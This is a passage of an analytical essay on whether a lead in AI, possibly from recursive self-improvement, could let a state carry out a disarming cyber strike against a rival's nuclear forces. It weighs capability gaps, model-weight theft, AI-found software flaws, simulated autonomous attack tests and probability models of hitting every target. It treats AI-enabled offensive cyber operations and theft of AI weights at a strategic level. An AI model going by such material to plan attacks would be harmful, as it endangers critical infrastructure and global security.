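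Anthropic then gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 11 weeks inside the company to examine that claim. METR published its findings in November. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast on easily measured kinds of task in October 2026 as a year earlier. METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, so the company may or may not have crossed its threshold. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR ruled out larger training runs as the cause, but found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the key stages of training entirely by itself.

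This is the best evidence so far for the first premise, but outsiders can't check the most important part because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public version. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that the company was about to sell shares to the public. A company in that position benefits from appearing to improve quickly, though none of this makes the estimate wrong.

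The research work itself may have accelerated more than the overall figure suggests. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI assistance does not directly give a company more chips or data. To double the overall pace, it would therefore have to speed up the research work by much more than a factor of two. If the work has accelerated more than overall progress, the diminishing returns that might stop an intelligence explosion are already limiting the gains.

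OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also shows rapid but uneven gains by agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent at launching them. OpenAI says people remain central to the work.

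A doubling of speed could be a single jump, after which progress continues at the new pace or fades. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the loop was strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their figures, doubling software quality adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is about 1, the loop sustains itself only if those points roughly double research productivity, which requires a gain of 15 per cent per point. They estimated the actual gain since early 2025 at about 9 per cent per point, which is too little, but they think it has been rising.

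The result is sensitive to both of its main inputs. Cunningham and colleagues took r to be 1 because one estimate has software improving threefold a year while research effort also triples. Another estimate they list has software improving tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. However, the 9 per cent figure comes from Anthropic engineers' impression that AI made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider "very likely" too high. If AI had only doubled their productivity, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point, below the threshold on either estimate of r. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly because it had too few respondents and because people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

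AI is probably speeding up AI research, perhaps substantially by late 2026, but the public evidence does not show that the acceleration sustains itself.

### What an explosion would give the attacker

An intelligence explosion would supply better hacking AI and turn a short lead in time into a large lead in ability. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that the idea appeals to people who favour an AI race because, if AI can greatly accelerate AI research, both human-level AI and the power to dominate other states seem near. The paper then questions whether winning the race would bring that power. Cunningham and colleagues think small differences in technical skill between companies or states could become large differences in power. The change could also catch a rival unprepared. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, calls automated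 AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though the experts who attended disagreed about how likely this was.

Faster AI research would improve some abilities more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gains to come first in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Much of hacking is like this, because an AI can try exploits on a test copy of the target system millions of times and see whether they work. It can't test in the same way how a rival's officers would react when their systems fail. Rapid self-improvement might therefore give the attacker an enormous stock of exploits without a comparable understanding of what would happen after using them.

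The attacker also doesn't need an intelligence explosion to get better hacking tools. In its *Technical primer* of November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that automated AI research could bring AI that is useful for offensive cyber operations sooner. If an explosion would only speed up the arrival of such systems, slower progress might produce them too. An attacker might then end up with very capable AI even if the first premise is false.

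### Sulmeyer's argument from a shortage of experts

Sulmeyer expects AI to relieve the shortage of experts, which could happen without AI improving itself. He argues that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved tactical results, meaning limited effects that don't decide a conflict. He blames the shortage above all, but also the difficulty of predicting effects and complicated classification systems. He thinks AI will also affect those two limits, but not to the same degree.

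An attacker who wants to hit everything at once needs a lot of skilled labour. By a rough estimate, if preparing an attack on each of the 250 or so systems in the American nuclear command network took five experts six months, preparing all the attacks together would take about 1,250 experts, who would all have to be very good and keep the secret. A state might struggle to find that many. AI agents are much easier to multiply, and Anthropic already had about 30,000 of them doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Those agents weren't hacking nuclear networks, and most may not be capable of it. But once one agent can do an expert's work, running another thousand mainly takes more computing power.

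This makes large attacks more plausible. An attacker who could previously prepare ten operations might prepare hundreds, and could keep access to the targets as their owners changed the software. But Sulmeyer's conclusion falls far short of showing that a disarming strike is possible, because an operation can have strategic effects, such as disrupting an economy for months, while leaving every missile usable. Even if AI completely removed the shortage of experts, the attacker would still need a way into the systems that carry launch orders, and would need all of them to stay disabled for long enough. The effects of an attack would also still be difficult to predict.

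Some analysts doubt even the more modest claim. According to an article in Lawfare, automation lets attackers do more with less, especially those with few resources, but there is little evidence that it makes their operations more effective. *AI in Cyber Conflict*, from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, makes the same objection. A thousand operations that each cause a day's inconvenience would not add up to one that disarms a state. The objection is weaker if past operations were limited by the number of experts, since a larger workforce could then attempt things that small teams never could. Both articles rely on evidence from past operations, none of which had thousands of expert-level agents.

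The argument is weakened more if rapid self-improvement no longer gives the attacker an advantage over its rival. AI experts would be cheap for both sides. A rival with similar agents could use them to search its own networks for implants and repair its own software, and it would know its systems better than the attacker did. An attacker might still have a wide advantage over a state with little AI, which could include some of the smaller nuclear powers. Against a rival with comparable AI, the attacker would need another advantage, such as far more chips to run its agents on.

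## Is a lead of a few months long enough?

How well a rival's AI could protect it depends partly on how far behind that AI is. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says he thinks a lead of "a year or two or three" could bring as decisive a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq in 1991, and that "a couple years" would mean complete dominance. He allows that "mere months" might be enough, but only in a rapid intelligence explosion, so an argument that relies on a lead of months must also assume such an explosion. If AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace, his text supports treating a lead of one to three years as decisive.

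### From months to a capability gap

A lead matters because of the capability gap it produces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there may be no single level of AI that lets whoever reaches it dominate everyone below. If AI progress were divided into numbered levels, for example, reaching level 30 might bring little advantage over a rival at level 29 but a decisive one over a rival at level 15.

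The size of the gap depends on how fast AI improves. One common measure of AI ability is the task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate and both sides improve equally fast, the leader's horizon is 2^(lead / doubling time) times the rival's. With a six-month lead and a four-month doubling time, that is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so the leader's AI would have a 28-hour horizon when the rival's had a 10-hour one.

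In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. For hacking tasks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an estimate of eight months from November 2025, revised to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI does not know whether they mark the start of a faster trend. The last column below uses the fifty-fold gap forecast in *AI 2027*.

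| Doubling time | Gap from a 6-month lead | Gap from a 12-month lead | Lead needed for a fifty-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 45 months |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 2.4 times | 5.9 times | 27 months |
| 4 months (a round figure) | 2.8 times | 8 times | 23 months |
| 89 days (METR, January 2026) | 4.1 times | 17 times | 16.5 months |

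Task horizons are an imperfect measure of hacking power. An AI that can handle tasks three times as long isn't necessarily three times as dangerous, and a 50% success rate is poor for an operation in which nearly everything has to work. The ratio could also understate the importance of a lead. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with the best American ones. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American government's AI testing centre.) The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser and asked it to write exploits. The leading American models produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 did so for none.

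A modest lead can therefore mean that one AI can do a particular job while another can't do it at all. But this test measured attack, and a defender can find and repair a flaw without a working exploit, so Kimi K3 could still be useful for defence even though it scored zero.

### The fifty-fold gap in AI 2027

The most detailed attempt to connect a lead to the results of a cyber campaign is *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*. It measures an AI's ability by its "hacking horizon", which is how long a team of five experts would need for a hacking task that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. Dean forecasts that by December 2027 the leading American company's AI will have a hacking horizon of 200,000 hours and its Chinese rival's will have one of 4,000 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, those tasks would take the team 100 years and two years respectively.

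Nobody can extrapolate current hacking tests that far. Dean started from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions, and expected AI to solve all of them by the end of 2026. After that, he assumed that hacking ability would grow along with AI's power to speed up AI research, so the forecast of a fifty-fold gap already includes an intelligence explosion. In his figures, the American hacking horizon grows from 400 hours in August 2027 to 200,000 in December, doubling about every two weeks. At that rate, a lead of two and a half months is enough for a fifty-fold gap, but if the horizon doubled every four months, the same gap would require a lead of nearly two years.

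To estimate what such a gap could achieve, Dean used a poll of ten participants in an AI security workshop in January 2025. They were asked to imagine the United States and China sabotaging each other's AI development, and to estimate how much longer the American AI's hacking horizon would have to be for the United States to gain at least one extra month of lead within three months. The group's answer was 23.2 times, which Dean treats as a range of roughly 10 to 50. This is an informed guess about a kind of conflict that nobody has seen, and another ten people might have given a very different number.

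In the forecast, the fifty-fold advantage slows China's AI research by 40 per cent. Judging by Dean's example of how to read these percentages, the Chinese AI makes research 200 times faster instead of about 333 times. As in the story itself, China's AI project survives because of its air gaps and internal divisions. The Chinese AI is also still useful for defence. It can replace a team of 200 top experts on hacking tasks that last about a month, while the American AI can replace a team of 6,000.

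If a fifty-fold advantage only slows a well-protected AI project, it may not be enough to disarm a well-protected nuclear force. A 40 per cent slowdown is useful to a saboteur, but an attacker who stops 40 of a rival's 100 nuclear weapons still faces the other 60. In other ways, a disarming strike may be easier than sabotaging research. It could begin with complete surprise and might need to work for only a few hours, whereas a saboteur has to keep up the damage for months against people who know they are under attack. Some military networks may also be easier targets than a new, purpose-built research site. Dean doesn't estimate how large a gap a disarming strike would need, and his poll can't be used to estimate it.

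### How far behind rivals were in 2026

Most public estimates of the lead in 2026 compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose makers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run them. The strongest open-weight models came mainly from China, so the comparison also shows roughly how far China was behind the United States. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average in general ability. The lag in hacking looks somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that in October the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of cyber capability.

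AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate depends on the kind of test. On short tasks that each tested a particular skill, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February. On a longer attack across a simulated company network, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. The longer attack is more like a real operation, but AISI treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise puts GLM-5.2 level with February's best on hacking, and with a model from December on general ability.

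Estimates of how far a model lags can differ widely. In its April tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI found it about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's published results implied a lag of about two months. Its figure is more convincing because CAISI committed to its set of tests beforehand and included some that weren't public. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, similarly finds that public tests may understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. An attacker with a short lead needs to know how much of it remains, but if estimates for a model that anyone can download differ by a factor of four, a government would find it very hard to measure its lead over a rival's secret military AI.

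News coverage makes the lead look even less stable than it probably is. In July, the day after Kimi K3's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how the model had unsettled earlier estimates of a six- to 12-month lead. Kimi K3 had done very well in rankings of general text and web design, but a week later UK AISI and CAISI reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China's top models were only 3 per cent behind. That figure compares scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, and converting it to months requires knowing how quickly scores rise. Later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI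 ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag might grow to nine months as the United States restricted access to chips and AI companies made their models harder to copy.

These estimates of the lag range from about two months to a year. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. At METR's faster rate, a full year gives a factor of 17, which is still less than the workshop participants thought necessary to slow a rival's research, let alone disarm the rival.

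Public models may not show who has the most advanced AI, since a company or government on either side could keep a better system private for months. Measured lags also show only how long open models took to match February's best closed ones, and AISI warns that they don't predict how soon anyone will match the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Theft and imitation

A rival can catch up faster by taking the leader's work than by repeating it. The most direct way is to steal the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that determine how the AI behaves. In *AI 2027*, China is about six months behind until it steals the weights in early 2027. At an AI security workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would probably steal an advanced American company's weights before 2030, according to Dean. People who attend such workshops may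 worry about theft more than most, but they also know more about the companies' defences.

Research ideas are much harder to protect than weights. A large model's weights take up several terabytes, so a company can watch for unusually large transfers. Dean thinks the most important ideas from a month of research would fit into about 10 kilobytes, or a few pages of text. He estimates that around 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access to such ideas in late 2024. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the essential recipe in a one-hour call. He argues that Chinese companies have the practical experience to use it because they already train large models successfully.

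Imitation is slower than theft but needs no break-in. One method is distillation, in which a company trains its own AI on the answers of a better one. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese companies owe much of their recent progress to distillation, though several of them deny it. The method may work less well for hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible explanation for that model's weak results. A plausible reason for the difficulty with hacking is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against dangerous cyber requests, which would leave an imitator with few good examples to learn from.

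None of this guarantees that the rival will catch up. A stolen model still needs chips to run on, and it falls behind once the leader improves on the original. But a single theft at the wrong time could do great damage to a plan for a cyber strike, because the rival would then have the AI that found the flaws in its networks and could use it to look for them again.

Smaller nuclear powers with little AI of their own may not need to steal a model, because they can download open-weight models that are only months behind the best. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Searching a country's networks for flaws would cost far more and still need skilled staff, but a state wouldn't have to build its own advanced AI first.

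A rival that can neither steal nor imitate the leader's AI might use force. Wright (2026), in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, mentions an estimated American lead of seven months. He argues that if the lead lasted as AI became nearly powerful enough to bring "utter dominance", China would have a growing incentive to strike first, for example by attacking Taiwan, whose factories make the advanced chips the United States relies on. A lead large enough to make a disarming strike possible could therefore provoke a war before the leading country was ready to carry out that strike.

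### What the attacker has to finish in time

The attacker's time starts when its AI can find the flaws the plan depends on, and it starts to run out when the rival's AI can find them too. In that time, the attacker has to find the flaws, get access to the target networks, place the implants, plan the strike and decide to go ahead.

RAND's classes of cyber operation, which Dean uses to describe attempts to steal from AI companies, give some idea of how long an operation takes without advanced AI. A criminal group of about ten professionals needs several months. A standard operation by a leading state's hackers takes about 100 people and a year. The highest-priority operations take around 1,000 people and several years, and draw on equipment and access built up over decades. These figures are for single operations, and a disarming strike would combine a great many.

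AI could greatly shorten the expert work in a cyber operation, but part of the operation's time is spent waiting. Suppose a year-long operation consists of eight months of work and four months of waiting for a technician to carry an infected laptop across an air gap. If AI does the work ten times faster, the operation still takes nearly five months. An attacker with a six-month lead would then have about a month for everything else. Running more agents would let the attacker prepare many operations in parallel, but it would not shorten the wait for the technician.

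An attacker that had broken into some of the networks years earlier could use its new AI to extend that access and spend most of the lead on the hardest targets. Defenders can be slow too. At the November 2024 workshop, 15 of 27 participants doubted that even a government with a budget of more than $100 billion could bring an AI company up to the highest level of security in less than six months. Nuclear forces start from a very different position, but a state that discovered serious weaknesses in them might also be unable to fix everything before the strike.

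Deciding whether to strike may take up as much of the lead as the hacking. Aschenbrenner also wants the leader to be able to pause for perhaps six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its AI is safe, and says that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. A government that spent a six-month lead on such a pause would have no time left for the strike, unless its rival paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly says that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

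## Do software flaws found by machines favour the attacker?

How much an attacker gains from a lead in AI depends partly on what its rival can do with a weaker AI. Both sides can use AI to search for software flaws, the attacker to exploit them and the defender to repair them. The strike argument's third premise requires offence dominance. Whether these searches produce it depends a lot on what happens after someone finds a flaw.

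### From finding a flaw to fixing it

An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit for it. Defence takes more steps, because somebody has to find the flaw, the software's maker has to write a patch, and every owner of an affected machine has to install it. AI can speed up the search for both sides, and it can write patches as well as exploits. It does much less to speed up installation, where delays often have little to do with programming. A hospital patching its scanners, for example, has to find a time when no patient needs them and check that they still work afterwards.

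Slow patching becomes more dangerous as exploits become quicker to write. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a 2017 finding by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart that turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks on average. Suppose a railway takes five weeks to install a patch. Attackers can learn of the flaw from the patch, so one who starts work the day it is released and needs three weeks to write an exploit has two weeks left to use it. If AI cuts the writing to a day, the attacker has nearly five weeks, even with no new flaws found. To limit its exposure to two weeks again, the railway would have to install patches within 15 days. In the Chrome test of July 2026, the best American models could already write the most serious kind of exploit for about half the flaws.

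Some owners can't install a patch because the maker has stopped supporting the software or the flaw is in the hardware. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, notes that hardware flaws can be difficult to patch. Armed forces keep ships and aircraft for decades, so this probably affects them more than it affects a web company. When an AI finds flaws that the owner can't patch, the owner may still be able to disconnect the system or put other defences in front of it.

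Defenders can also be slow to adopt AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) describes a July 2025 roundtable of about fifty experts, who blamed slow adoption less on the technology than on organisational and regulatory obstacles, such as the cost of connecting new tools to existing systems. They thought AI had not yet changed the basic balance between offence and defence, but they met before the much stronger hacking models of 2026 appeared.

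Defenders have their best opportunity to fix flaws before the maker releases the software. The maker has the source code, the human-readable text of a program, and can search it for flaws. If the maker removes a flaw at this stage, no one has to install a patch for it later. An attacker often has only the finished program, which is harder to analyse. The maker loses this advantage if the software is open-source, because anyone can read the code, or if an attacker has stolen the source code.

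### Does the supply of flaws run out?

A simple model shows why the number of flaws matters. Suppose a system has K usable flaws, and the defender independently removes each one before the attack with probability q. The defender removes all of them with probability q^K, so at least one remains with probability 1 − q^K.

| Usable flaws (K) | Defender removes 90% | Defender removes 99% | Defender removes 99.9% |
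|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A defender who removes 99 per cent of flaws is fairly safe if there were only 10, but has probably missed at least one if there were 100. If there were 1,000, even a defender who misses just one flaw in a thousand has probably left at least one.

In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) takes the pessimistic view of K. He describes most modern software as "dense" with vulnerabilities and thinks complex systems contain an "effectively inexhaustible" number of them, at least while people develop software as they do now. On that view, better AI will keep finding more vulnerabilities, and the defender will never eliminate them all.

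However, K counts only the flaws that would help an attacker reach a particular goal, which may be a small fraction of the mistakes in the software. A defender can also reduce K by using less software. A device that only checks whether messages are authentic has far fewer places for a flaw than an office computer. For some programs, a mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of flaws. Lohn points out that even a superintelligent AI could not directly break software that has such a proof, though it might attack the proof's assumptions, such as that the hardware works properly.

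The model leaves out the attacker's search. It treats any remaining flaw as an opening, but a flaw is useless to an attacker who never finds it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model both searches. Let N be the total number of flaws, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds, each at random. The attacker can expect to hold

A × (N − D) / N

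zero-days, because a share (N − D)/N of its finds will be flaws the defender has missed. Neither side can find more than N.

When two sides search equally hard for flaws in a system that has 10, and each finds one, they will probably find different ones. The attacker then has an average of 0.9 zero-days, meaning flaws the defender has not found. That average rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 when each finds nine and to zero when each finds all ten. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps in a long front until it is large enough to cover all of it.

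Their formula also suggests that a big lead in AI helps an attacker much more against a rival that has hardly searched its systems than against one whose weaker AI has already found most of the flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, so the attacker expects nine zero-days. If the attacker's AI improves until it finds all 100, it will have 90. But if each side has already found 80, the attacker expects 16, and finding the remaining flaws raises that only to 20.

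This is encouraging for defenders, but some of the assumptions behind it favour them. The model counts a flaw as harmless once the defender discovers it, as though every owner installed the patch that day. It also assumes that no new flaws appear, although AI is helping programmers write more code, which gives defenders more to protect. And it treats all flaws as equally hard to find. If the rival's AI can't recognise the 20 most difficult flaws, more searching won't help, and those may be the ones a better AI would exploit.

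Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the two sides search for flaws independently, which understates defenders' chances. Similar AI systems might tend to find the same flaws, in which case the attacker would often find ones the defender had already found. They conclude that the short-run effect of automation is "ambiguous", but they think it would decisively favour defence in the long run if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

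Nobody has shown that defenders can find enough flaws to protect the systems a disarming strike would target. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued, long before current AI, that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, so defensive searching does little to deprive them of zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result when both sides find only a few of the flaws. The disagreement is over whether AI will let defenders find more than that.

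### Other advantages of attack and defence

Finding flaws is only part of an attack, so even a clear answer about flaws would not settle the overall balance between attack and defence. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, Slayton (2017) argues that both attack and defence get easier as an organisation becomes better at managing complex technology. She also objects to calling all of cyberspace offence-dominant. She thinks the balance can be sensibly discussed only for specific operations with specific goals, between specific adversaries. For example, a criminal who steals from whichever company has the weakest password faces a quite different balance from a state that tries to disable a rival's launch orders.

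Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours offence and nine that it favours defence, and considered how AI of increasing ability would affect each. He found no single answer. Security experts commonly hold that the best attackers can get into any target given enough time. If so, AI attackers at the level of human experts would often beat even expert AI defenders. But Lohn points out that this assumes plenty of undiscovered flaws and techniques remain for the attackers, which again depends on how large K is.

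Defenders would keep some advantages even if both sides had excellent AI. They decide how to connect their machines and can change the connections in a crisis, perhaps cutting off an intruder just as it is about to act. They can also run a large AI system next to the network it protects. An intruder inside that network must rely on a small model, use the victim's computers or send data to a larger model outside, and the last two options risk discovery. Lohn gives the example of a gigabyte of software, which a defender can easily scan for flaws, while an intruder would risk being noticed if it scanned the software or copied it out.

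Defenders also rely on several barriers. Suppose each barrier independently stops nine attempts out of ten. One attempt in 100 gets past two barriers and one in 1,000 gets past three, so adding a barrier cancels out a tenfold increase in the number of attacks. This is a good reason to doubt that large numbers of AI agents would overwhelm a careful defender. The argument is weaker if the agents learn from their failures, because their later attempts will then be better. But repeated failures also give defenders more chances to notice the attack and trace it.

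Writing in September 2025, Withers thought AI was on balance helping defenders, because it let them monitor huge networks and respond at machine speed. He then considered three developments that could reverse this. He said he gave them more space than the case for defence because a reversal would be so destabilising, not necessarily because the evidence for it was stronger.

The cost of running the best AI can favour the attacker. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, but a thorough search by an advanced model can require a lot of computing power each time. If a search costs $50,000 per program, a state with 2,000 important programs would have to spend $100 million to search them all, while an attacker could spend $50,000 to search one. This difference helps a spy or a criminal, who can choose the easiest target, more than it helps an attacker who has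 to disable nearly all of a rival's systems.

Withers also worries that AI could automate a whole attack, from choosing the target to causing the damage. Sophisticated operations often take months to prepare, and he thinks this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Faster preparation would let a state start planning once it knew what it needed, instead of breaking into many systems years ahead in case they proved useful.

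His other concern is that AI makes mistakes, and that these mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. A defensive AI that wrongly shuts down a power station causes the harm it was supposed to prevent, while an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage can often try again. This argument is convincing when applied to most attackers, but an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power could face retaliation after one serious mistake. It would probably need its AI to be at least as reliable as the defender's.

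Arguments about machine-found flaws don't cover attacks that use stolen passwords or deception, which could succeed even if a defender fixed every flaw. Some experts at the July 2025 roundtable expected attackers to rely more on deceiving people as AI helped defenders repair software faster. AI also makes convincing impersonation easier.

### AI in simulated attacks

The best public evidence on whole attacks in 2026 comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. Its main test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. The institute estimates this would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

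In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the same test in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, chance alone could explain the difference. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that no model, including the earlier Mythos Preview, had completed it before.

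These results show that AI can carry out a long attack without human help, not just find isolated flaws. But the simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the AI was not penalized for setting off alerts. The simulations also began after the attacker had gained initial access, which may be the hardest part of attacking a system behind an air gap.

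By a rough calculation, active defenders might greatly reduce an AI's chance of success. If an AI completes all 32 steps in 60 per cent of attempts, and each step is equally difficult, it succeeds at each one about 98.4 per cent of the time. If defenders then have a 5 per cent chance of catching and expelling it at each step, its overall success rate falls from 60 per cent to about 12 per cent. A patient attacker could try again, but by then the defenders would know what to look for. According to The Decoder, AISI is building harder tests that include active defences.

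The simulated targets also differ from hardened military ones. An attacker may be unable to get a copy of military software to search for flaws, and a military network may have no lasting connection to the outside. But military equipment can be old and slow to patch, and fewer outsiders examine its software. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, so the test results don't show whether an AI could break into a network that carries launch orders.

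Sceptics doubt that Mythos Preview was such a big advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence against the most alarming predictions about criminals, but it is weaker evidence about states, which have strong reasons to keep their best exploits secret until they need them.

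AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to "secure the world's most critical software". Showing that such efforts work would require data on how many of the newly discovered flaws owners had patched, and how long the patches took to reach old or critical systems. Spending totals and counts of discovered flaws don't measure patching, which is the slowest step.

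A programme like this is also less useful against a disarming strike than against crime, because it works by letting defenders use a model before attackers can. In the strike argument, the attacker is the state with the best AI, so it already has early access, and it is very unlikely to share the model with the rival whose forces it plans to disable. The rival might still benefit indirectly if it uses some of the same commercial software and installs the resulting patches.

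### Offence dominance in the strike texts

The best-known texts on disarming cyber strikes say little about why software flaws found by machines would favour the attacker. Mitre assumes this advantage in his example of a splendid first cyber strike, and *AI 2027* includes it only as part of the story.

In his security supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean takes a different view of the longer run, writing that through 2028 he would "tentatively expect both sides to be approaching a defense favoured limit". This prediction concerns American and Chinese attempts to sabotage each other's AI projects, and he doesn't extend it to armed forces. He gives little explanation beyond observing that as attacks improve, so do the AI agents that patch bugs and devise new defences.

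Aschenbrenner's version needs a weaker premise, that the gap in capability is wide enough. He imagines superintelligence attacking armed forces that have none, so the attacker could win even if defence had the advantage between equals. But if Dean's limit also applied to military networks, the attacker would have to strike before the rival's weaker AI had found and fixed most of the flaws the strike relied on.

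## Would shared software let one attack reach every target?

An ordinary intruder needs only one way in. A criminal who fails against 99 hospitals and gets into the hundredth can still collect a ransom. A state trying to disarm a rival has to disable every system that could be used to retaliate, because the rival may be able to strike back with a single one that was missed.

Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists several advantages that attackers usually have, including being able to pick the weakest target and to keep trying until one attempt works. A disarming attacker must compromise every target, and it can retry only until the strike begins. Lohn also notes that AI could let an attacker go after a police station, a dam, an electric grid and a fire department at once, which raises the odds of compromising at least one of them. But the chance of compromising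 all of them falls with every target added.

### The odds of hitting everything

Suppose a rival has 100 systems that could each carry out or order retaliation, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of disabling any one of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of disabling all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If every system runs the same software and a single flaw gives access to them all, the attacker has to succeed only once, so the chance of disabling all 100 is 99 per cent.

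Either way, the attacker disables 99 of the 100 systems on average. If the systems are independent, one or two usually survive. If they share a flaw, none survive 99 times in 100, and all 100 survive the other time. The difference matters little to a saboteur who only wants to do damage, but an attacker who fears even one survivor would much prefer shared software, which is why the argument needs the monoculture premise.

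Most real forces would fall between these extremes, with several groups of systems and shared software within each group. The table assumes that one flaw exposes every system in a group and that the groups are independent.

| Groups with separate software | Chance of disabling everything, at 99% per group | At 90% per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 2 | 98% | 81% |
| 5 | 95% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
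| 100 | 37% | Under 0.01% |

A few systems that differ from the rest can affect the attacker's chance of success more than the large majority that share software. Suppose 90 of the 100 systems share a flaw that gives the attacker a 99 per cent chance of disabling them all together, while the other ten are purpose-built and the attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance against each. The chance of disabling all 100 is then about 0.1 per cent.

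The answer also depends on how many survivors the attacker can accept. If an attack has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each of 100 independent systems, the chance that no more than one survives is 74 per cent, and that no more than two survive, 92 per cent. Two working supply networks out of 100 would hardly save a conventional army, so an attack on conventional forces probably does not require the targets to share software. But two surviving routes for a nuclear launch order could be enough to allow a retaliatory strike that destroys the attacker's cities.

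### An unstated premise

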